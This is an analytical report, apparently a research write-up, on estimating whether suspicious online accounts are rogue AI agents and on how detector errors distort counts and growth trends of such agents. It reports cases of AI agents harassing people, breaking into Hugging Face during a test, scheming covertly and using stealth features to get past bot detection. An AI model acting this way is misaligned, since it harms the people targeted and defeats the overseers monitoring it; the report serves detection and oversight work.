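| Rogue agents per 1,000 sightings | Probability if the clues are independent (ratio 150) | Probability if two share a cause (ratio 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 43% | 23% |
| 20 | 75% | 55% |
| 100 | 94% | 87% |

Nobody has measured this rate, and the closest published figures measure something else. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count works out to about 4 scheming incidents per 1,000 transcripts, but people had chosen to share those transcripts. AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs, but that figure comes from a single flawed hacking test.

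The best source for the base rate would be a random sample of suspicious sightings that investigators pursue until they find the operator or establish that there isn't one. Even then, a handful of confirmed cases would leave the rate uncertain. If investigators confirmed one rogue agent among 200 sightings, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about 0.01% to 2.8%. With a combined ratio of 60, the probability that the illustrative account is a rogue agent could be anywhere from under 1% to 63%.

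Unresolved cases widen the range further. If 40 of the 200 investigations had reached no conclusion, the share of rogue agents in the sample could be anywhere from 0.5% to 20.5%. Leaving those 40 out would be a mistake, since an agent with no operator is probably one of the hardest cases to resolve.

The sample must also resemble the sightings an analyst is judging, because a honeypot's visitors and a newspaper's tips will have different base rates. If a monitoring system flags only accounts that are active at all hours, the base rate among flagged accounts already reflects that clue, and multiplying by 3 would count it twice.

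Until somebody measures the rate, it seems best to calculate the verdict for several plausible rates and publish every result. If the conclusion changes from one rate to another, the overall verdict should be "undetermined".

### Adding a third explanation

The likelihood ratios in this calculation are a worse problem than its base rate. They have to compare a rogue agent with "anything else", but an analyst would have to take them from tests. The browser studies compared agents with scripts or people, and did not compare rogue agents with delegated ones. Like a rogue agent, a delegated agent with an attentive owner can work all night, answer quickly and adapt to new rules.

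Suppose the 995 other sightings consist of 795 scripted bots and 200 delegated agents, and that the three clues are 60 times more probable for either kind of agent than for a script. (To keep the example small, it leaves out human impostors and false flags.) For each explanation *i*, with base rate *b* and probability of the clues *L*:

P(*i* | clues) = *b*ᵢ*L*ᵢ ÷ (sum of *bL* over all the explanations)

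| | Scripted bot | Delegated agent | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings per 1,000 | 795 | 200 | 5 |
| Relative probability of the three clues | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Product | 795 | 12,000 | 300 |
| **Probability** | **6%** | **92%** | **2%** |
| Relative probability of a host's record | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| New product | 795 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| **New probability** | **4%** | **64%** | **32%** |

The probability of a rogue agent drops from 23% to about 2%. The clues were good evidence against a script, but they mostly raised the probability of a delegated agent, which was 40 times more common than a rogue agent to begin with. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help, because even ruling out a script completely would leave the probability of a rogue agent at only 5 in 205, or 2.4%.

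Only evidence that distinguishes rogue agents from delegated ones can change this. The last three rows of the table add the hosting company's record that the agent moved to a new server after its operator's account closed. If such a move is 20 times as probable for a rogue agent as for the others, the probability that the agent is rogue rises to 32%, but a delegated agent is still twice as likely.

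Behaviour alone seldom distinguishes an autonomous AI agent from a human-operated bot. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that is told to reduce cancellations, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. The person who receives the messages can't tell this agent from one built to harass people.

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers: technical (how an intrusion worked), operational (its overall design and the attacker's profile), and strategic (who was responsible and why). Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic one, and more technical detail doesn't necessarily reduce it there. Whether a model was running is mostly a technical question, but telling a delegated agent from a rogue one is a strategic question because it depends on whether anyone wanted what the agent did.

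Rid and Buchanan would probably dislike the table. They argue that no routine can calculate attribution, criticise "faux-precision" in other researchers' models, and warn that "Abstraction can conceal a lack of insight." The analysts they consulted were all sceptical of linear checklists. Their warning about abstraction is fair, since writing an invented ratio as 20 doesn't make it more accurate. But an analyst who writes "the evidence strongly suggests a rogue agent" also relies on a base rate and a set of ratios, and readers can't challenge them because they are unstated. The steps needn't run in strict order. A new record may suggest an explanation that nobody listed, in which case the analyst should start again.

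### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies already have a well-known method for weighing rival explanations. Richards Heuer, who helped develop the techniques US intelligence analysts use, described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He calls the method "surprisingly effective" and recommends it for controversial issues because it leaves an audit trail.

The analyst draws a grid with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst can drop evidence that fits every explanation equally well. The analyst then adds up only the negative scores for each explanation, and the one with the least evidence against it ranks first. In the remaining steps, the analyst tests whether the ranking depends on a few pieces of evidence and lists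 what to watch for in future.

For the illustrative account, the grid would count the sensible change of plan against a script. It would also usefully show that the three clues don't separate the delegated agent from the rogue agent, because all three are consistent with both. But the method has no step for base rates, so the grid would leave the two tied even though delegated agents are 40 times more common.

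*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the method in a randomised experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in the method and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts read about a prisoner from one of four tribes and were told each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. They then estimated the probability that the prisoner belonged to each tribe.

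The method didn't make the analysts' probabilities more accurate, although the trained analysts were much better at judging which traits were informative. Analysts who used it were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 33. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it.

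Two simple corrections worked better. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they took 5 points off each. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from adding the second and third analysts. But averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from cancelling out extreme guesses rather than from pooling insight. Averaging also ranked the four tribes more accurately, which it did not do for random answers.

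This is fairly good evidence that the method doesn't improve arithmetic with known probabilities. It is weaker evidence about suspected rogue agents, where the hard part may be thinking of the right explanations and spotting fakes. The analysts didn't have to do either, because they received a complete list of tribes and were told that the prisoner had taken a truth serum. The researchers also calculated the right answers as if the 12 traits were independent, which is seldom true in real cases. A grid still seems worth drawing as a record of what the analyst considered, as long as somebody calculates the probabilities separately.

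### Probability and confidence

A probability of 32% could come from thousands of investigated cases or from a guess, so intelligence agencies report confidence separately from probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines probability as how likely a statement is to be true, and confidence as how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is. Analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

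British and American agencies both turn probabilities into standard phrases, but the phrases differ. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, defines the American ones. A 43% chance is a "realistic possibility" in Britain and "unlikely" in the United States. A 23% chance is also "unlikely" in the United States but falls between two British bands. The British guidance recommends words because numbers can look too precise, but a number with a range would avoid both that problem and the problems with the phrases.

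ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Despite this rule, agencies still disagreed about what confidence meant, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate", according to a 2019 critique from the US National Intelligence University. According to the same critique, the two measures aren't fully separate, because near-certainty requires good evidence. It would make no sense, for example, to say that one country will almost certainly invade another and then express low confidence in that judgment.

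Companies use the same language more loosely. Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025. That phrase could mean that state sponsorship is very probable, or that the evidence for it is solid. It also applies only to who the attackers were, not to how much of the work the AI did.

A report on the illustrative account might read: "This is probably a delegated agent (64%), but it may be a rogue one (32%). We have low confidence in these figures because nobody has measured how common rogue agents are. If between 1 and 20 of every 1,000 sightings are rogue agents, the chance that this account is one ranges from 9% to 65%."

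### Which mistake is worse?

Whether 32% is enough to act on depends on the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the account is a rogue agent, *F* the cost of acting when it isn't one, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which means when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The threshold therefore differs from one action to another. The costs below are again illustrative.

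| Action | *F* : *M* | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a host to preserve its logs | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Suspend the account for a day | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Announce publicly that it is a rogue agent | 9 : 1 | 90% |

The case for a cautious threshold is strongest for public announcements. If investigators label a criminal's delegated agent "rogue", people may stop looking for the criminal. An accusation can also fall on bystanders, since the trail after the Hugging Face intrusion led first to bystanders' accounts and servers. False alarms use up scarce time too. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, reports that a single well-supported attribution takes an analyst weeks. If each flagged account had a 32% probability of being a rogue agent, investigators would pursue about two other accounts for every rogue agent they found.

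The case for a permissive threshold is that waiting can do harm and evidence can disappear. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop suspicious activity in one test run, and 12 days later agents in another run broke into Hugging Face. Visible damage is also a poor guide to urgency. Rid and Buchanan observe that damage often determines how much effort goes into an investigation, and an intrusion with no obvious damage may get none. But OpenAI's agents traded messages on public wikis for weeks without doing anything dramatic, and an agent may be much easier to stop at that stage.

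It therefore seems sensible to set a low threshold for quiet, reversible steps and a high one for public claims. In the example, the original 2% was just enough to justify asking the host to preserve its logs. Those logs could supply the record that raised the probability to 32%, which would justify a short suspension but not an announcement. (If the account is attacking people, its host should suspend it whoever is behind it.)

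ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to minimise the risk of being wrong. Analysts can use "undetermined" to avoid them, so the entry should always include the probabilities and name the record that would settle the case.

### Four answers and a second reader

A single label such as "rogue" also hides which part of the judgment is weak, so it is better to record separate answers to the four questions inside "is it autonomous?" *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes whose system acted in a state cyber operation, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. A finding on one of these doesn't imply a finding on the others.

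The entry for MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer might look like this, using the maintainer's own odds for the first three answers.

| Question | Answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Was software acting? | Yes, 95% | Login records that point to a person posting by hand |
| Did a model choose the words? | Yes, 95% | Model providers' logs with no matching call |
| Did a person direct or approve the post? | Probably not; 25% that someone did | The operator's messages from before the post |
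| Could anyone stop it, and did anyone want this? | The operator could stop it; whether they wanted the post is unclear | Dated copies of the agent's instructions |

People still disagree about the third answer, but the fourth is enough to rule out a rogue agent, a difference that a single label would not have shown.

A second analyst should then answer the same questions from the same records without seeing the first analyst's answers. Rid and Buchanan warn that investigators tend to find what they or their managers expect, and an analyst whose job is to find rogue agents will naturally expect to find them. A second reading can also catch technical mistakes. Gruber and Hilgert note that when an OpenClaw agent delegates work to a helper, the agent's instructions can appear in the helper's transcript as coming from the "user". A hurried reader could mistake them for a person's orders.

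The simplest measure of agreement, the share of cases on which both readers give the same answer, is misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose each reader calls 5 of 100 sightings rogue, but they agree on only 2 of those. They give the same answer in 94 cases, which sounds excellent. But two people who each picked 5 sightings at random would be expected to agree on 90.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

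kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

The readers agree only modestly by this measure. Analysts should calculate kappa for each of the four questions, since readers will probably agree more often about whether an account is automated than about whose wishes it serves.

The two readers can agree closely and still be wrong, because a forged log can fool both. Their verdicts also come from the same records, so they aren't independent evidence. If each reader puts the chance of a rogue agent at 30%, the combined estimate should stay at about 30%.

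## How classification errors distort counts and trends

When rogue agents are rare, classification errors don't cancel out in the total count, because there are far more ordinary accounts to flag by mistake than rogue agents to miss.

Suppose a monitoring system examines 10,000 sightings in three months, and 50 of them are rogue agents. (All numbers in this running example are invented.) With a sensitivity of 0.80, the system flags 40 of the 50. With a specificity of 0.98, it also flags 2% of the other 9,950 sightings, or 199. It raises 239 flags in total, although there are only 50 rogue agents, and its positive predictive value is 40 ÷ 239, or about 17%.

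### From flags to an estimate

Epidemiologists call the share of sightings that a system flags the *apparent prevalence*. If *p* is the true share of rogue agents, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

apparent prevalence = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp)

In the example this is 0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0239, or 2.39%, nearly five times the true share of 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen showed how to work backwards to the true share in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

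apparent prevalence = *p* × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*p* = (apparent prevalence + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags the system would produce if there were no rogue agents. The denominator scales up the remainder to account for the agents the system misses. Here, 0.0039 ÷ 0.78 = 0.005, which is the right answer. The formula fails if Se + Sp = 1, because the system is then as likely to flag an ordinary account as a rogue agent, so its flags carry no information.

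With these error rates, the number of flags would match the number of rogue agents only if 9.1% of sightings were rogue. The system overcounts when the share is lower and undercounts when it is higher.

### False growth

Now suppose that over the next three months people run many more ordinary bots and agents, which adds 10,000 sightings, none of them of a rogue agent. The system wrongly flags 200 of these, so its flags rise from 239 to 439, an increase of 84%.

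Suppose instead that the total stays at 10,000 and the number of rogue agents doubles to 100. The system flags 80 of these and 198 others, so flags rise to 278, an increase of only 16%. Doubling the number of rogue agents therefore raises flags much less than a busy season for harmless bots does.

The positive predictive value (PPV) explains the difference:

growth in flags = PPV × growth in rogue agents + (1 − PPV) × growth in everything else

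With a PPV of 17%, about five-sixths of the trend in flags comes from the accounts that nobody meant to count.

Dividing the number of flagged sightings by the total helps a little. In the busy season the flagged share falls slightly, from 2.39% to 2.20%, while the count surges, even though the number of rogue agents neither falls nor surges. Publishing the total alongside the count lets readers see that there were more sightings to classify. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) makes a similar comparison, between a 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents and a 1.7-fold rise in posts discussing scheming.

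In medicine, false cases alone have produced apparent outbreaks. The US CDC's *Outbreaks of Respiratory Illness Mistakenly Attributed to Pertussis* describes a New Hampshire hospital that identified 134 suspected cases of whooping cough among its staff in 2006, most of them with a positive or unclear result on a quick genetic test (PCR). The hospital tested and treated 978 people, sent them home until their results came back, and vaccinated 4,524. Laboratories failed to grow the bacterium from any of 192 samples, including samples from 27 of the suspected cases. This method misses many true cases, but even if it detected only one in five, it would miss 27 true cases in a row just 0.2% of the time.

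The same kind of error may have affected national figures. Between 1997 and 2005, the number of US cases confirmed by PCR rose while the number confirmed by growing the bacterium stayed stable. False positives could explain this, but so could a real increase in cases if doctors were increasingly using PCR to confirm them. CDC also lists fading immunity and greater awareness among doctors as possible reasons for the rise.

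### When the error rates move

The correction handles both of the changes above because it uses the system's error rates, which stayed the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the correction on AI systems that grade other AI systems and found that its average bias stayed under 0.7 percentage points when the true share of good answers shifted. Positive predictive value is much less stable. It drops from 17% to 9% in the busy season, so an analyst who multiplied the new flags by the old 17% would report 73 rogue agents instead of 50.

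Sensitivity and specificity can also change, which makes the correction inaccurate. The last column of the table shows the estimates an analyst would get by still using 0.80 and 0.98.

| What happened | True number of rogue agents | Flags | Change in flags | Estimate with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 239 | | 50 |
| 10,000 more ordinary sightings | 50 | 439 | +84% | 50 |
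| Rogue agents double | 100 | 278 | +16% | 100 |
| Specificity falls to 0.96 | 50 | 438 | +83% | 305 |
| Rogue agents double and sensitivity falls to 0.40 | 100 | 238 | 0% | 49 |

Specificity is likely to fall as ordinary bots improve. A system that recognises rogue agents partly by their sensible replies and round-the-clock work will flag more delegated agents as those agents get better at both. A fall of only two percentage points doubles the number of false flags, and the corrected count of rogue agents is then six times too high.

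The last row shows hidden growth. If real rogue agents learn to look human while their numbers double, the two changes can cancel out, and both the flags and the corrected estimate stay flat. Agents already have some means of hiding. Fayolle and colleagues found stealth features in every open-source web agent they tested, and two of the tools, Crawl4AI and BrowserUse, advertise that they can get past bot detection. (Such features sometimes backfire, as the same study showed, so they don't always lower sensitivity.)

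Burstyn, Goldstein and Gustafson (2020), in *Towards reduction in bias in epidemic curves due to outcome misclassification*, examined how testing errors could hide growth in early COVID-19 data from Alberta and Philadelphia. They tried to infer the test's accuracy from the daily counts of positive and negative results. They found that specificity was high, but could learn almost nothing about sensitivity, which could have been anywhere from 60% to 90%. If sensitivity was falling, the true epidemic was growing faster than the reported one. On one day in March, Alberta might have had almost 120 cases among the people it tested instead of the 62 it reported. Counts of rogue agents have the same weakness, because the same number of flags can come from a few agents that are easy to spot or many that are hard to spot.

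A change of detector can also make the count jump. When Wang and colleagues tested seven AI browsing agents for *FP-Agent*, Cloudflare's bot detection caught one and their own classifier caught all seven. A website that received equal numbers of visits from each agent would report seven times as many AI visits after switching from Cloudflare's detector to theirs.

### When one platform produces most of the errors

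An average error rate can also hide large differences between platforms. Suppose the original 10,000 sightings come from two platforms on which rogue agents are equally common. Platform B hosts many experimental bots that the system misclassifies, so specificity there is only 0.94. The average across both platforms is still 0.98.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
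| Rogue agents | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Flags | 112 | 127 | 239 |
| Estimate using the average specificity | −62 | 112 | 50 |

The system flags 6.4% of sightings on B and 1.4% on A, so the rate of rogue agents appears more than four times as high on B. Applying the average specificity to each platform makes the distortion worse, giving estimates of minus 62 rogue agents on A and 112 on B. The two errors cancel in the total, which may be why nobody notices them.

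The trend now depends on where new traffic arrives. If 2,000 more ordinary accounts appear on B, they add 120 flags and the total rises by 50%. The same accounts on A would add 20 flags, a rise of 8%.

Error rates can also differ between models. If one company's model writes in a way that triggers the detector, its agents will seem to go rogue more often than others, and a popular new release will look like an outbreak of rogue agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a comparable error when one AI system graded the answers of two others. On biology questions, the grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. A correction that used a single set of error rates for both ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. The bias from sharing error rates is proportional to 1 ÷ (Se + Sp − 1), so it is worst for weak detectors.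 Analysts comparing platforms or models should therefore measure the error rates separately for each.

### Doubling times

A growing count invites people to calculate a *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. If the count grows at a steady rate *r*, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *r*. For two counts taken three months apart, this works out to

doubling time = 3 months × ln 2 ÷ ln(later count ÷ earlier count)

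In the busy season, flags rise from 239 to 439 and the formula gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, although the number of rogue agents isn't growing. When the number of rogue agents does double in three months, flags rise only from 239 to 278 and the formula gives a doubling time of 14 months.

False cases can also make growth at a constant rate appear to speed up. Suppose the number of rogue agents doubles every three months while total sightings stay at 10,000. At first, most flags are false, and the doubling time calculated from them is 14 months. By the fifth doubling, most flags are true, and the calculated doubling time has fallen to 3.7 months. A commentator might wrongly conclude that growth had suddenly sped up.

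*Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* notes that a longer doubling time indicates slower transmission only if the reporting rate hasn't changed. In China, the rate changed as the authorities issued seven versions of the case definition between January 15 and March 3, 2020, broadening it in several steps. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated that three of these changes multiplied the share of infections counted as cases by 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2. Adjusting for the changes raised the estimated doubling time in Wuhan before its lockdown from 4.5 to 8.7 days.

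That distortion arose because the definitions caught more true cases, not because of false positives. Catching more cases helps patients but makes earlier and later counts impossible to compare. Anyone who broadens the definition of a rogue agent should apply the old and new definitions side by side for a while, so readers can see how much of a jump comes from the change in definition.

### Reproduction numbers

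The *reproduction number*, *R*, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. If *R* stays above 1, an outbreak grows, and if it stays below 1, the outbreak dies out. Epidemiologists often estimate *R* from the growth rate. In the simplest model, each case causes its new cases exactly *g* months later, and

*R* = *e*^(*rg*)

If *g* is one month, the busy season gives an *R* of 1.22. An analyst might report that rogue agents were spreading by themselves, although only the number of harmless bots grew. A real doubling of rogue agents every three months corresponds to an *R* of 1.26, but the estimate from the flags would be only 1.05.

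Even with the false cases removed, *R* would not have its usual meaning, because the formula assumes that existing cases cause the new ones. That is true of measles, which people catch from other people, but an agent usually exists because an operator started it. If the number of agents that operators start doubles every three months and a fixed share go rogue, the formula still gives 1.26, even though no agent has produced another.

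Epidemiologists face a milder version of this problem with infections that people catch from animals or bring home from abroad. *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases* (Roberts and Nishiura, 2011) showed that an earlier study had overestimated *R* for swine flu in New Zealand because it hadn't properly accounted for infected travellers.

Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues (2013), in *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses*, found a method that suits agents better. Each chain of infection starts with one person who caught the virus from an animal. That person infects *R* others on average, who infect *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average length of a chain is

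1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

One case in each chain came from an animal, so *R* = 1 − *G*, where *G* is the share of all cases that came from animals. The method needs no growth rate, and it works even if surveillance misses most cases, as long as each case is equally likely to be detected. For one strain of swine flu, pigs had infected the first detected person in three of six clusters. That suggests an *R* of about 0.5, though with so few clusters it could have been as low as 0.2 or close to 1.

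For rogue agents, operators take the place of the pigs. If operators launched 38 of the 40 true cases and other agents launched the remaining two, *R* is 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05, however fast the total is growing. False cases push this estimate down instead of up. If investigators forgot to remove the 199 false flags, all launched by people, they would get 2 ÷ 239, or less than 0.01. The estimate would also be too low if agents launched by other agents were harder to detect, which seems likely.

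When operators launch the cases, a doubling time describes how fast the count has grown but is a poor basis for a forecast. An epidemic tends to grow exponentially because each case can cause more cases. The number of launches depends instead on prices, new models and fashion, and can jump or collapse in a week. OpenAI was running a test when it launched the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A surveillance system that counted each agent would have recorded that one test as an explosive outbreak.

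However, *R* might become meaningful in cases like that attack, where some agents joined after receiving work from others over a shared message board. The behaviour was spreading between agents even though they weren't reproducing, and someone with the complete records could estimate how many others each participant had recruited.

### Investigating a random sample

The best way to correct totals is to fully investigate a random sample of cases, the same sample that would supply a base rate for individual verdicts. Similarly, CDC recommends trying to grow the whooping cough bacterium from at least some patients during a suspected outbreak.

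Checking flagged sightings takes less work than checking unflagged ones. In the example, investigators could examine all 239 flags and find the 40 true cases. If a larger system raised 23,900 flags with the same error rates, a random sample of 400 would usually put the PPV between 13% and 20%. Repeating the check every three months would also reveal a fall in specificity. If flags rose from 239 to 438 while the PPV fell from 17% to 9%, the flags would still include only 40 true cases.

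Finding out what the system missed is much harder. The ten missed rogue agents are hidden among 9,761 sightings that it didn't flag. If investigators examined a random 500 of these, they would have about a 60% chance of finding none. The usual upper limit after finding none in 500 is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, which would allow for as many as 59 missed agents. They would have to examine about 2,900 and find none before they could say that the system had probably missed no more than ten. Sensitivity is therefore likely to remain the weakest number in any count of rogue agents, and hidden growth the hardest error to rule out. (Releasing test agents with the owner's permission would help, but only if they behave like the ones that people are worried about.)

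In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the largest published check of agent incidents, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 reported incidents with the most detailed source they could find for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail such as a date or a model's name. Two reports contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. One of the two said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The incidents were not a random sample, but the results give some idea of the work involved in checking such reports.

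The check confirmed that 96% of the incidents had happened much as reported, which is encouraging. But it did not establish whether anyone controlled the agents, so those incidents did not necessarily involve rogue agents. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those, an agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Many of these agents were probably just careless and had an operator who could have stopped them.

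### Correcting the total

Analysts who can't investigate enough flags may prefer to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the total. They then need to carry through the uncertainty in the error rates, which usually come from a limited set of labelled cases. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. Let *a* be the apparent prevalence among *n* sightings. Suppose analysts measured sensitivity on *m* known rogue agents and specificity on *k* known ordinary accounts. Then

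variance = [*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + Se(1 − Se)*p*²/*m* + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)²/*k*] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose *m* is 100 and *k* is 500, a respectable test by the standards of this field. The standard error in the running example is then 0.82 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 50 rogue agents, with a 95% range from minus 111 to 211.

About 94% of that variance comes from the specificity term. When cases are rare, *p*² is tiny and (1 − *p*)² is close to 1, so the estimate's precision depends almost entirely on how well analysts know the false-positive rate. An error of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimate by about 128 agents, more than twice the true total. To show that the number of rogue agents was above zero, analysts would have to measure specificity on about 12,000 known ordinary accounts, more than the total number of sightings. Investigating the 239 flags would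 take far less work and give them more information.

The problem also arises with good medical tests. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on just 32 people without HIV.

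A range that extends below zero is awkward, and sometimes the estimate itself does too. If the system happened to flag only 180 of 10,000 sightings, the correction would give

(0.018 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78 = −0.0026

or minus 26 rogue agents. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, call such results "meaninglessly negative". A negative result does carry a warning, though. It indicates either that chance produced fewer false flags than usual or that the specificity is higher than the analyst thought. Replacing it with zero would hide that warning, and would bias the average upwards if analysts did it every time.

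Gelman and Carpenter recommend a Bayesian calculation instead. It starts with a range of possible values for the true share, none of them negative, and for both error rates, then gives more weight to the combinations that fit the data. They applied it to a disputed survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. The test had also been positive for 2 of 401 people known to be uninfected. The published estimate was that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, after adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the population. Without that adjustment, Gelman and Carpenter found a range from 0 to 1.8%, so false positives might have accounted for nearly all of the 50.

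*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (Baxter, 2020) reanalysed the same survey with an adjustment for the population. The usual approximation put the lower limit at 1.74%, while a full Bayesian calculation put it at 0.09%. The approximation goes wrong when the share of true cases is close to the false-positive rate, as is likely in any count of rogue agents.

The Bayesian approach's answer can depend heavily on the starting assumptions. When Gelman and Carpenter let the test's accuracy vary from one place to another, the upper limit for Santa Clara rose to 16%, because only three studies had measured sensitivity. They brought it down to 2.1% by assuming that accuracy didn't vary much. That assumption was reasonable for a blood test, but it would be harder to defend for a detector of rogue agents, which has to work on many platforms against agents that may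 be trying to evade it.

No statistical method can correct the count from a system that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI checker that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of error made by customer-service agents. In one batch it flagged nothing, so the correction had nothing to scale up and could not show how many errors there were. Similarly, a monitoring system's report of zero rogue agents means little unless somebody has measured the system's sensitivity.

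All these methods also assume that the error rates measured on labelled cases apply to the sightings being counted. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger labelled sample narrows the range but does not remove this assumption. If researchers calibrate a detector on their own test agents in spring, its error rates may be quite different on other people's agents in autumn.

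### Bounds when nobody knows the error rates

If analysts can't defend a single value for each error rate, they can choose a plausible range and report the lowest and highest results. Suppose they put sensitivity between 0.50 and 0.90 and specificity between 0.977 and 0.985. In the running example, the number of rogue agents could then be anywhere from 10 to 184 before the busy season and from 0 to 287 after it. These ranges overlap so much that the number might have risen or fallen, so an accurate chart would show both ranges instead of a rising line.

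The data can narrow the ranges a little. A system's false flags can't outnumber its total flags, so if it flags 2.39% of sightings, its specificity is at least about 97.6%, apart from chance variation.

Even a perfect count of the rogue agents among these sightings would not show how many there are elsewhere. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, addressed this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors tested mainly people with symptoms. Stoye assumed only that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as anyone else. Under that assumption, the infection rate among untested people could be anywhere from zero to the rate among tested people.

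If the 10,000 sightings came from a million accounts, the same assumption would put the rogue share of all accounts between 0.005% and 0.5%, a hundredfold range. Even this assumption is doubtful for agents, because a rogue agent that hides well may be less likely to attract suspicion than an ordinary bot. Without the assumption, the upper limit rises to about 99%.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) also calculates bounds, but argues that random testing of the population would narrow them more satisfactorily than stronger assumptions would. For agents, random testing would mean investigating accounts that nobody had found suspicious. If the true share were at the bottom of Stoye's range, investigators would have to examine about 20,000 accounts to find one rogue agent.

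## What has happened to real counts

The best-known count of AI misbehaviour outside laboratories comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane et al.), the paper behind the count, reported a 4.9-fold rise in incidents on X, from 65 in the 32 days starting October 12, 2025 to 319 in the 32 days ending March 12, 2026. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June.

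### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers don't intend. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only unintended. Their method has four steps:

1. A program searches X for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The words range from "gradient hacking" to "lie", "plan" and "yikes". This search produced 3,391,950 posts.
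2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. It kept 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 normally requires a transcript or screenshot in which misbehaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. 895 posts scored at least 5.
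4. Posts about the same event become one incident, which left 698.

The 183,420 are posts that passed a deliberately loose filter, and 99.5% of them then failed the scoring. People often wrongly describe them as transcripts, as the paper's own summary does.

The total depends heavily on the pass mark. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a pass mark of 6 would have left 182. A chart of those 182 would show whether the rise depends on borderline cases.

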